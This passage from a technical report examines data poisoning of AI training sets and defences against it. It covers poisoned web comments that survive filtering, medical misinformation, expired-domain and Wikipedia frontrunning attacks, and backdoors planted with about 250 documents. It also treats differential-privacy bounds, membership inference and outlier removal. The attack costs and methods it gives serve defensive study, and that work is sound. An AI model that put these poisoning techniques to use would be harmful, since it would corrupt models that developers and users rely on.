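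| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| Language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The three filters removed about 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters mostly discard pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, so they reduce the number of poisoned documents without making the remaining data much cleaner. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference.

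If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and 0.13% get through, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to a million pages and consider this achievable with automation. They posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for comments that moderators or spam filters would delete.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting keeps a text's content, which includes well-written falsehoods but not random tokens.

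### False medical claims

Medical misinformation can do harm without a trigger or any odd-looking text. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular pretraining dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (one in every 100,000) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

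The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models, so a hospital choosing a model could not have detected the poisoning from those scores.

The researchers therefore proposed checking the model's output instead of its training data. Their system compares medical statements in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. If the model recommends a drug for a condition and the graph doesn't link the two, the system flags the answer. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, this could catch around 90% of the harmful content.

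Checking outputs avoids most of the base-rate problem. The system checks only medical answers, and a poisoned model may give harmful ones far more often than one time in 400,000, the rate of poisoned documents in the earlier example. Checking outputs also works whether an error came from an attacker, an outdated web page or the model's own mistake. But it needs a field with an organised body of facts, and the graph of those facts has to be current. A true statement about a new treatment would look the same as a false one until someone updated the graph.

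The source of the text also offers some protection. According to the study's supplementary information, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which a developer has more reason to trust than an anonymous web page. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often, but the names of particular drugs are among the rarest terms, so a few false articles about a drug would make up a larger share of the text on their subject.

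### Checking where the data came from

Records of origin can catch poisoned text that reads normally. The NSA and its partners cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, on expired domains and Wikipedia edits. The paper calls the takeover of expired domains split-view poisoning, and it also proposes inexpensive defences. LAION-400M lists roughly 400 million captioned images, and according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of them, or about 40,000 images, for about $60.

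Cryptographic hashes stop this attack. The curator uses a function to compute a short code from each file and publishes it with the link. Anyone who downloads the file repeats the calculation and discards the file if the codes differ. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so the check works as well for one altered file as for a million, and it needs no threshold or reference distribution. But it also rejects files that a site has resized or compressed for harmless reasons, and matching codes don't prove that a file was clean when the curator first saw it.

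For the same reason, hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot so that the poison becomes part of the official copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that such edits could reach about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. The NSA and its partners advise sites to take snapshots in random order, or to freeze edits long enough for reviewers to examine them. Either measure forces an attacker to keep the false text online longer, although reviewers may still overlook a subtle change.

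General web crawls are the hardest case because there is no trusted original from which to compute a hash, and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This could be fairly effective when combined with deduplication. If a text had to appear on ten sites and was then kept only once, an attacker would need 2,500 placements to insert 250 different poisoned documents. But most legitimate pages also appear on only one site, so applying this rule to text would discard much of the corpus.

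A list of trusted sites would lose less, but the comment experiment shows that such a list can still let in untrusted text. A reputable newspaper may let strangers comment below its articles, and a crawler stores those comments under the newspaper's name. Developers would have to record who wrote each part of a page, or at least remove the comments before training.

The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better systems for establishing trust exist. Companies that build the largest models are unlikely to follow that advice, and the agencies accept that filtering at this scale can only be a best effort. They also recommend keeping a signed record of where all data came from and how it has changed. If someone later discovers a backdoor, the developer can use this record to find other documents from the same source, including those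 that no filter flagged.

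## What differential privacy guarantees against membership inference and against poisoning

Filters and provenance records keep poisoned data out of the training set, while DP-SGD keeps every training example and limits its influence on the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) describes the standard version of DP-SGD.

### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, each step takes a batch of examples and computes their average gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change. DP-SGD alters the step as follows:

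1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each example.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit *C* shrinks to length *C*, so *g*ᵢ becomes *g*ᵢ / max(1, ‖*g*ᵢ‖ / *C*).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
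5. Move the parameters in the opposite direction to the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running account.

If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, points out that clipping has to come before averaging. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have a gradient of zero and one has a gradient of length 100. Their average has length 1, so clipping the average at 1 would change nothing, and the one example would determine the step. If the developer clips each gradient at 1 first, that example moves the average by only 0.01. This requires computing each example's gradient separately, which is the slowest part of DP-SGD.

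After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most *C*, and the noise partly hides that change. But the noise also obscures what the batch as a whole has to teach, especially in a large model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with σ = 0.614. Noise in a billion coordinates has a total length of about

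0.614 × √1,000,000,000 × *C* ≈ 19,400*C*

The clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to at most 1,000*C*, so the noise would be much larger than their sum. Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, whose clipped gradients could add up to about 518,000*C* if they all pointed the same way.

Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 for the whole run. Their method gave 1.26, which lowers the factor e^ε from about 11,400 to 3.5. The training and the noise are the same in both cases and only the proof differs, so a published ε is an upper limit that a better proof may lower.

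### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an attacker examines the finished model and answers "member" or "not a member" for one record. Let *S* be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member", *D* a training set with the record, and *D′* the same set without it. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that training on *D* produces a model in *S*. The false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for *D′*. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

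TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged, and for the models outside *S*. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, or

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

The attacker can't exceed either limit, so the lower one applies. The table shows this lower limit for δ close to zero. The last column gives the highest possible chance that a flagged record is a member if 10% of the records the attacker tests are members. The odds of membership before the attack are then 1 to 9, and the attack can multiply them by at most e^ε.

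| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 10% FPR | Highest share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of training-set members. At ε = 8 and the same false positive rate, the limit rises to 99.97%, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

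These limits hold for any attacker, including one with unlimited computing power who can see the model's parameters. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all the other training records. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, but an attacker who poisons a differentially private model still can't exceed the limit for its value of ε.

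The guarantee covers one record, but a person may have several. If a hospital trains with ε = 1 and a patient has five records in the data, a membership inference attack on that patient can have a true positive rate up to e⁵ ≈ 148 times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the true positive rate rises from 0.27% for one record to about 15% for all five.

### Attacks on models without differential privacy

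Shokri and colleagues published the first well-known membership inference attack on neural networks in 2017. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, then trained a classifier to recognise how the shadow models responded to their own training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) collects the results of this attack and 12 later ones. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, the 2017 attack identified 86% of members but also flagged about 32% of non-members. By the second formula, differential privacy with ε = 1 would have limited the attack to identifying 75% of members at that false positive rate.

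Carlini and colleagues' 2022 LiRA attack produces far fewer false positives. The table shows the results Jebreel and colleagues report for it on ordinary models. The last two columns show the limit at ε = 1 and the smallest ε that would have allowed the measured result, both for a negligible δ.

| Dataset | FPR | Members identified | Limit at ε = 1 | Smallest ε that permits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
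| Purchase-100 (shoppers) | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.27% | 3.7 |
| Texas-100 (patients) | 0.1% | 33.2% | 0.27% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.001% | 2.2% | 0.0027% | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.001% | 11.2% | 0.0027% | 9.3 |
| ImageNet (images) | 0.001% | 0.85% | 0.0027% | 6.7 |

On the patient records, training with ε = 1 would have reduced the attacker's success by a factor of at least 120. Four of the five results would still have been possible under a guarantee of ε = 8.

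An attacker can sometimes infer membership from only part of a record. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only some of a record's features but has full access to the model. The attack fills in the missing features with values that minimise the model's loss, then uses anomaly detection to test whether the completed record looks realistic. If the known features come from a training record, the filled-in values tend to be plausible. On a collection of images with 40% of the features missing, a random member scored higher than a random non-member about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

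Differential privacy also limits this measure. Applying the two formulas across all false positive rates gives a maximum of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Guaranteeing a maximum of 60% would require an ε of about 0.4 or less.

Jebreel and colleagues, however, cite research in which membership inference barely outperformed guessing against large models trained on large and varied datasets. They also note that attacks like LiRA need reference data that closely resemble the training data, which is a problem when the target is a language model that a company has fine-tuned on private data. If the attacker has to use other data, these attacks produce many more false positives.

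### How serious the attacks are

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions, and that defences such as differential privacy often cost more accuracy than they are worth. They examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset and asked whether:

- the target's accuracy on training data was within 10 percentage points of its accuracy on new data (10 of the 37 combinations with enough information passed)
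- the target's accuracy was within 5% of the best published result (12 of 50 passed)
- at least 95% of flagged records would be members if 10% of all candidates were (16 of 61 passed)
- the attacker could carry out the attack without heavy computation (5 of the 13 attacks passed).

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. In the CIFAR-100 test of the 2017 attack, for instance, the target model classified only 20% of new images correctly, so nobody would have deployed it. LiRA needs 32 to 256 additional models. The same record may test positive against one model and negative against another that differs only in its random starting point.

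This is a good reason to distrust headline figures from badly overfitted models, but a weaker reason to abandon formal protection. The test for heavy computation compares the attacker's computation with the amount needed to train the target, and an attacker may be able to train even 256 copies of a small hospital model. By the review's calculation, LiRA passes the reliability test on the Texas patient records, because if one in ten candidates were a member, about 97% of the records it labels as members would be members.

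Jebreel and colleagues also say that an attack is a real threat only if the attacker can be certain about the person's sensitive details. If the training data cover only part of the population, someone else might share the details the attacker knows, so the person can plausibly deny the inference. But an insurer may refuse a customer on a strong suspicion. They accept that membership alone can be sensitive when everyone in the data has the same condition, as in the hospital example. Their review covers classifiers and leaves language models and image generators to future research.

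They recommend training on a sample of the population, replacing unusual values with synthetic ones, or taking steps to reduce overfitting. These measures may preserve more accuracy than DP-SGD, but they don't limit what a better attack could achieve.

### Measuring privacy with poisoned records

Developers can also test how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) did this with poisoning attacks in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. A deliberately unusual record has a more detectable effect on a model than an ordinary one, so it makes a more demanding test.

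Such an audit reverses the first formula. The auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, then measures how well a test can distinguish them. If the test has a given true and false positive rate, the real ε must be at least

ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

If the test flags 20% of the models trained with the record and 2% of those trained without it as having been trained with the record, ε is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If the auditor inserts *k* poisoned records instead of one, they must divide this lower bound by *k* and adjust for δ.

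A simple audit needs a lot of computation to confirm a large ε. If the auditor trains 1,000 models without the record and the test gives no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect test would therefore show only that ε is at least about 5.8.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a weak audit can make DP-SGD look far more private than it is. Earlier researchers had audited models trained on CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8 and measured a value below 1, even though they could insert gradients of their own choice into the training. The 2023 paper used a more detailed mathematical description of the algorithm's privacy and measured a value close to 8, while the strongest older method reached about 5. The same method can reveal faulty software, because a measured value above the theoretical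 one means that the program doesn't provide the stated level of privacy.

An outsider who can only query the model has much less power than these auditors. A developer who publishes a model with ε = 8 may well be safe from such a person, but that safety depends on the attacker's limitations rather than on the privacy guarantee.

### The accuracy cost in VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a recent Google model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

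| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data and training methods of Gemma 2. The general knowledge score fell the most in relative terms, likely in part because many facts appear in only a few places and a private model can't learn much from a few sequences.

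The researchers then tested whether the model could reproduce its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact matches and none that differed by 10% or less, while every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some text. This tests for copying, a more severe leak than membership inference. A model could pass and still have a slightly lower loss on its training data, which an attacker could use to infer membership. But at ε = 2, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.74% of the training sequences.

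Google's guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a long document fills several of them. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a sequence that occurs twice, the factor rises from e² ≈ 7.4 to e⁴ ≈ 55. For one that occurs seven times, it is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A developer who wants to protect whole documents or people has to remove the duplicates or define the guarantee for larger units.

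According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases, and its performance depends heavily on settings such as the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate and batch size.

### What the guarantee means for poisoned records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how well differential privacy protects a model when an attacker controls *k* records. The poisoned dataset differs from the clean one by *k* changes, so the developer can apply the definition once for each. For any set *S* of bad outcomes,

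Pr[poisoned training gives *S*] ≤ e^(*k*ε) × Pr[clean training gives *S*] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε))

Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that approves a particular fraudulent payment. The table shows how far poisoning could raise this probability when δ is zero.

| Poisoned records | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest probability at ε = 0.1 | Highest probability at ε = 1 |
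|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% | no useful limit |
| 100 | 22,000 | over 99.9% | no useful limit |
| 250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The guarantee is strong against a few poisoned records but weakens quickly as their number grows. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for that many records would require an ε of 0.004, and VaultGemma's ε is 500 times larger.

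If the bad outcome is extremely unlikely without poison, the limit stays useful for more poisoned records. If the probability is one in a trillion on clean data, 250 poisoned records at ε = 0.1 could raise it to at most about 7%. This holds only if δ is zero or almost zero, because the second term of the formula also grows with the number of poisoned records. With a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, that term alone would be far above 1.

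The size of the training set affects the guarantee only through ε. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a range of settings, ε grows with the share of the data in each batch and with the square root of the number of steps. If a developer doubles the training set but keeps the batch size, noise and number of steps fixed, ε falls by about half, and the same limit covers twice as many poisoned records. Unlike in the pretraining experiments, more clean data helps here because the developer uses it to get a stronger guarantee.

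Ma and colleagues also calculated how many records an attacker has to change. They measure how far an attack is from its goal, for example by the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If δ is zero, dividing the expected value of this measure by τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε changes. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes at least 24 changes at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1.

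These are minimum numbers, and real attacks needed more. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. On a small artificial dataset of 317 records with ε = 0.1, changing 10 records achieved little, but the attack grew steadily more effective as the number rose from 20 to 100. On medical records of 310 patients, the attacker could make the model tend to classify a small group of abnormal spines as normal. With ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

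None of the attacks did as much damage as the theory allows. The researchers suggest two explanations: the theory doesn't account for how a particular model learns, and their attacks may not have been the best possible. Given the experience with privacy audits, a developer shouldn't assume the first explanation is right.

### Clipping and noise against real attacks

DP-SGD can also hinder poisoning at settings far too weak to guarantee anything. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in a different direction. Clipping shortens the long gradients, and noise disrupts their direction. Hong and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately.

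In the first tests, the attacker added a single correctly labelled example to make a model misclassify one chosen input. The table shows how often this worked and how much of its original accuracy the model lost because of the defence.

| Data | No defence | Clipping only | Accuracy lost | Clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 47% | 9% | under 10% | 9% | under 10% |
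| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | – | 1% | 4% | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 21% | 48% | 21% | 15% |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single poisoned example. On CIFAR-10, however, the clipping limit had to be so low that the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Adding noise gave the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

Clipping worked much less well when the attacker could add several examples. On Purchase-100, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit in the main tests. The strictest limit raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Each example can still contribute a gradient of length *C*, and five gradients that point the same way add up to 5*C*.

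Adding enough noise stopped most of these attacks, but it also made the models much less accurate. On Purchase-100, the success rate against a simple linear model fell to 7%, and the successful attacks needed an average of 27.5 poisoned examples. That model lost 75% of its accuracy. A neural network resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that clean gradients shrink as the model learns, while DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise. They suggest reducing the noise as the gradients shrink, although this would no longer satisfy differential privacy.

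How well clipping protected overall accuracy depended on the type of poison. When the attacker added mislabelled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data, an undefended model lost 2.8% of its accuracy and a model with clipping lost 1.1%. Adding noise made the result worse. Against a stronger attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping at the same limit didn't help, and a stricter limit increased the loss from 18% to 22%.

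That stronger attack used 4,320 poisoned pictures, including 3,970 copies of a single coat. Hong and colleagues call this unrealistic. A check for duplicates would find the copies immediately but would miss the single, carefully altered example that clipping handles well. A developer can therefore gain more from combining duplicate checks with clipping than from improving either one.

Many developers can't afford to train a large model privately from the start, so Hong and colleagues also tried using DP-SGD for only the original training or only the update. When they updated an ordinary Purchase-100 model with DP-SGD, attacks with a single example succeeded 18% of the time instead of 47%. When they trained the original model with DP-SGD and updated it normally, the rate was 17%. Attacks with several examples still succeeded 62% of the time when only the update used DP-SGD, and every time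 when only the original training did.

### Private training as an aid to anomaly detection

A filter can fail because the model has already learned the poison, as the loss filter did on the Enron emails. To address this, Du, Jia and Song (2019) trained the model with differential privacy so that it would learn less from outliers and backdoored examples, which makes both easier to detect.

The bound by Ma and colleagues helps explain why this can work. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the model's loss on one of the poisoned examples. If δ is zero, *k* poisoned records cannot reduce the expected loss below e^(−*k*ε) times its value under clean training. Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a loss of 5 on a backdoored image, compared with about 0.2 on ordinary images. With ε = 0.1 and ten poisoned images, the expected loss is still at least 1.8, so flagging images with a loss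 above 1 would probably catch many of them. With 250 poisoned images, the guaranteed minimum is practically zero.

Detection may still work beyond that point, since real attacks fall short of the theoretical limit. But an attacker who adds enough similar poisoned records can teach even a private model the backdoor, and their loss will then be low again.

A private model also learns less from rare but legitimate records. The record of a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may have as high a loss as a poisoned record, and a filter that removes both will make the final model worse for such patients. The bias that DP-SGD can introduce would then also affect the choice of training data. A hospital would need to review the flagged records, or at least check whether they come disproportionately from small groups.

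A developer can train a private model solely to score the records, remove the suspicious ones, and then train the model they will release in the ordinary way. This avoids most of the loss of accuracy from private training, but the released model has no differential privacy guarantee.

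## Whether cleaning or profiling data reduces membership inference

Neither an outlier filter nor a statistical baseline can replace differential privacy, because removing some records does not limit what the model reveals about the rest. A hospital that filters its training data for poison may therefore still train a model that reveals who its patients were. Filtering often reduces accuracy less than DP-SGD does and is easier to add to an existing pipeline.

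If a few outliers cause most of the leakage, a developer might be able to reduce membership inference by removing them and training normally on the rest. A model can learn what birds look like from thousands of ordinary photographs, so one more changes the model very little. A mislabelled or very strange photograph has few others like it, and the model may be able to fit it only by memorising it. The model's loss on that photograph then depends heavily on whether it was in the training set, which makes membership easy to infer. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that even models designed to generalise well can leak information about a small portion of their training data.

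### Removing the most exposed records

In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested whether removing the most vulnerable images reduces membership inference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and attacked them with LiRA to measure how often the attack judged each image's membership correctly. They then removed the 5,000 images that were easiest to identify, trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack. This test favored filtering, because an ordinary outlier filter has no information about which records an attack can identify.

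The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The expected figure is the attack's success on the same 45,000 images before the removal. The last row gives the limit on any attack's success against a differentially private model, if δ is negligible.

| Training data | Members identified at a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| All images | 1.5% |
| Expected after removing 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Measured after removing 5,000 and retraining | 0.6% |
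| Highest possible rate with ε = 1 | 0.027% |

The removal more than halved the attack's success, and the models lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. But the attack still identified six times as many members as expected, and about 22 times as many as ε = 1 would allow. A stronger attack might have identified more.

Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another. This can happen with a support vector machine, the type of classifier in the Enron experiments. The records closest to its decision boundary determine where the boundary lies, so the model leaks information about them. If the developer removes them, the next closest records determine the boundary, and the model leaks information about those instead.

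In the neural networks, a few similar outliers had been masking each newly exposed image. Removing all 5,000 raised LiRA's accuracy from 71% to 90% on the ten images whose exposure rose most, excluding images with duplicates. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each of the ten raised it to 82%. The researchers also chose ten images that had been almost perfectly safe, with an attack accuracy of about 51%. Removing 25 others for each raised this to 57% on average and about 61% in the worst case. A person could therefore become easier to identify because other people withdrew their data. An attacker who controlled some of the records could request their deletion for this purpose.

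The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the effect. The lists of the 5,000 most exposed images from two separate sets of 100,000 models shared 4,974 images, so measurement noise was not responsible. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, barely changed the attack's success, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The effect also remained when the researchers removed duplicates first, and when they removed the outliers 100 at a time over 50 rounds.

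### Later tests of the onion effect

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed any addresses it reproduced from the training text, and fine-tuned the original model afresh on the remaining data. The new model reproduced addresses that the first fine-tuned model had not.

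The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion, and other prompts might still have produced some. The newly exposed addresses had already been easy for the first model to predict, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start. Like the test on VaultGemma, this experiment measured copying, not membership inference.

Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, although random removal had made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models on the unchanged data. The models trained after a deletion always revealed more new addresses than these did. When the researchers instead doubled the number of addresses in the training set, the number they could extract with one sampling method rose from 57 to 283, and some of the increase came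 from addresses already in the original set.

*The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) removed three layers of outliers from image datasets. The remaining images became more vulnerable to membership inference, and the models became less accurate. The paper warns that removal may also increase bias by reducing accuracy for underrepresented groups, but it found removal useful for balancing privacy, accuracy and fairness in some cases, particularly with private training.

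Developers can also keep the exposed records and train on them more cautiously. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) uses LiRA to find vulnerable records, then adjusts the noise and the records' weights during training to protect them with less loss of accuracy. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind and reports that it clearly reduced risk, but on one benchmark and against the same attack that had selected the records. The paper also points out that a safe result on an anonymity test may no longer hold after the data change. A hospital that relies on such tests would have to repeat them each time it retrained its model.

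### Why a filter gives no bound

A filter selects which records the model trains on, but unlike DP-SGD, it doesn't limit how much each of those records can influence the model. The hospital therefore can't use the low anomaly score of a patient's record to set an upper limit on the true positive rate of a membership inference attack on that patient.

A record can affect the model even if the filter removes it. Suppose a hospital has 100 records and its filter discards the five with the highest anomaly scores. If a patient with an extremely unusual record joins, the filter discards that record and only four of the original five, so the record that previously ranked fifth stays in the training set. An attacker who can detect that the model was trained on that record learns something about the new patient, even though the patient's own record was removed before training.

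Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) describe a membership inference attack that exploits deduplication in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. The attacker adds a copy of a target image with the wrong label. If the target is already in the dataset, a program that deletes all matching images removes both. If it isn't, the mislabelled copy stays and the model learns it. The attacker can therefore tell whether the target was in the dataset by checking whether the model learned the copy.

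On CIFAR-10, this attack identified 98% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while LiRA identified 2.7%. The attack identified only 41% when the program kept one copy of each exact duplicate. When the program kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, the researchers added eight images that resembled the target but not one another, and the attack identified 90%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated records leak much more than unique ones when nobody is attacking the filter.

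They also warn that deduplicating data before differentially private training can invalidate the privacy guarantee. DP-SGD protects against a change of one record in the data it receives, but adding one record to the original data may cause deduplication to delete several others. If a patient's record triggers the deletion of eight near-copies, the two deduplicated datasets differ by eight records. At ε = 1, the factor in the guarantee then rises from about 2.7 to about 3,000 (e⁸).

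A developer can avoid this by judging each record separately against a fixed rule, such as a limit on perplexity under a language model trained on other data. Adding one record to the original data then adds at most one to the filtered data, so the guarantee from DP-SGD still applies. However, many of the better poison detectors, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, compare records with one another, so a developer can't run one of them before DP-SGD and quote the same ε.

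### What a published profile reveals

Sharing a baseline can directly expose a person if it lists how often each value occurs, even though it contains only summary statistics and not the records themselves. If it shows one patient with a particular rare disease, anyone who knows a local person with that disease can make a good guess that the person's record is in the data.

Even common values can reveal membership if the profile contains enough of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed this with genetic data. Studies of disease often published how common each genetic variant was among their participants, partly to conceal the individuals. Someone who has a person's DNA profile can compare it with these frequencies. At each position *j* in the genome, the test calculates

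*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *Pop*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|

Here *Y*ⱼ is the share of the person's two copies that have the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), *Pop*ⱼ is its frequency in a similar reference population, and *M*ⱼ is its frequency in the study. A positive *D*ⱼ means the person is closer to the study than to the population. The test averages *D*ⱼ over all positions and checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain.

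In a study of 100 people, a participant with two copies of a variant whose population frequency is 40% raises its expected frequency in the study to 40.6%, which makes *D*ⱼ 0.006. The attacker learns almost nothing from one position, because the frequency in a random group of 100 people typically differs from 40% by about 3.5 percentage points. But a participant shifts every frequency slightly towards their own DNA, while the random differences tend to cancel out across many positions. The table assumes that all the variants have a population frequency of 40% and vary independently.

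| Positions published | Expected distance above zero for a participant, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 |

In laboratory tests, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor to mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, with no false positives, even when each person had contributed only 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged close relatives of the contributors, so an attacker may not need the target's own DNA.

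The strength of this test grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of published frequencies to people. A profile of 100 yes-or-no features from 10,000 emails would reveal very little about a typical email, with an expected distance of about 0.1 standard errors. More detailed profiles are riskier, such as a profile of every pair of 1,000 features, which contains nearly 500,000 frequencies. Many of these overlap, so they reveal less than the same number of independent frequencies, but they could still reveal far more than the 100 single features.

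The developer can make the profile differentially private by adding noise. Suppose a mail provider publishes the share of 10,000 messages that have each feature. One message can change a share by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the provider can hide this change with Laplace noise, a standard choice. If the provider wants ε = 1 for the whole profile, the noise on each share has to grow in proportion to the number of features.

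The table shows how much this would weaken a detector that compares the noisy profile with a new batch of 10,000 messages and raises an alarm at three standard errors. Each feature is assumed to occur normally in 30% of the mail.

| Features in the profile | Alarm threshold without noise | Alarm threshold with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
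| 100 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 42 |

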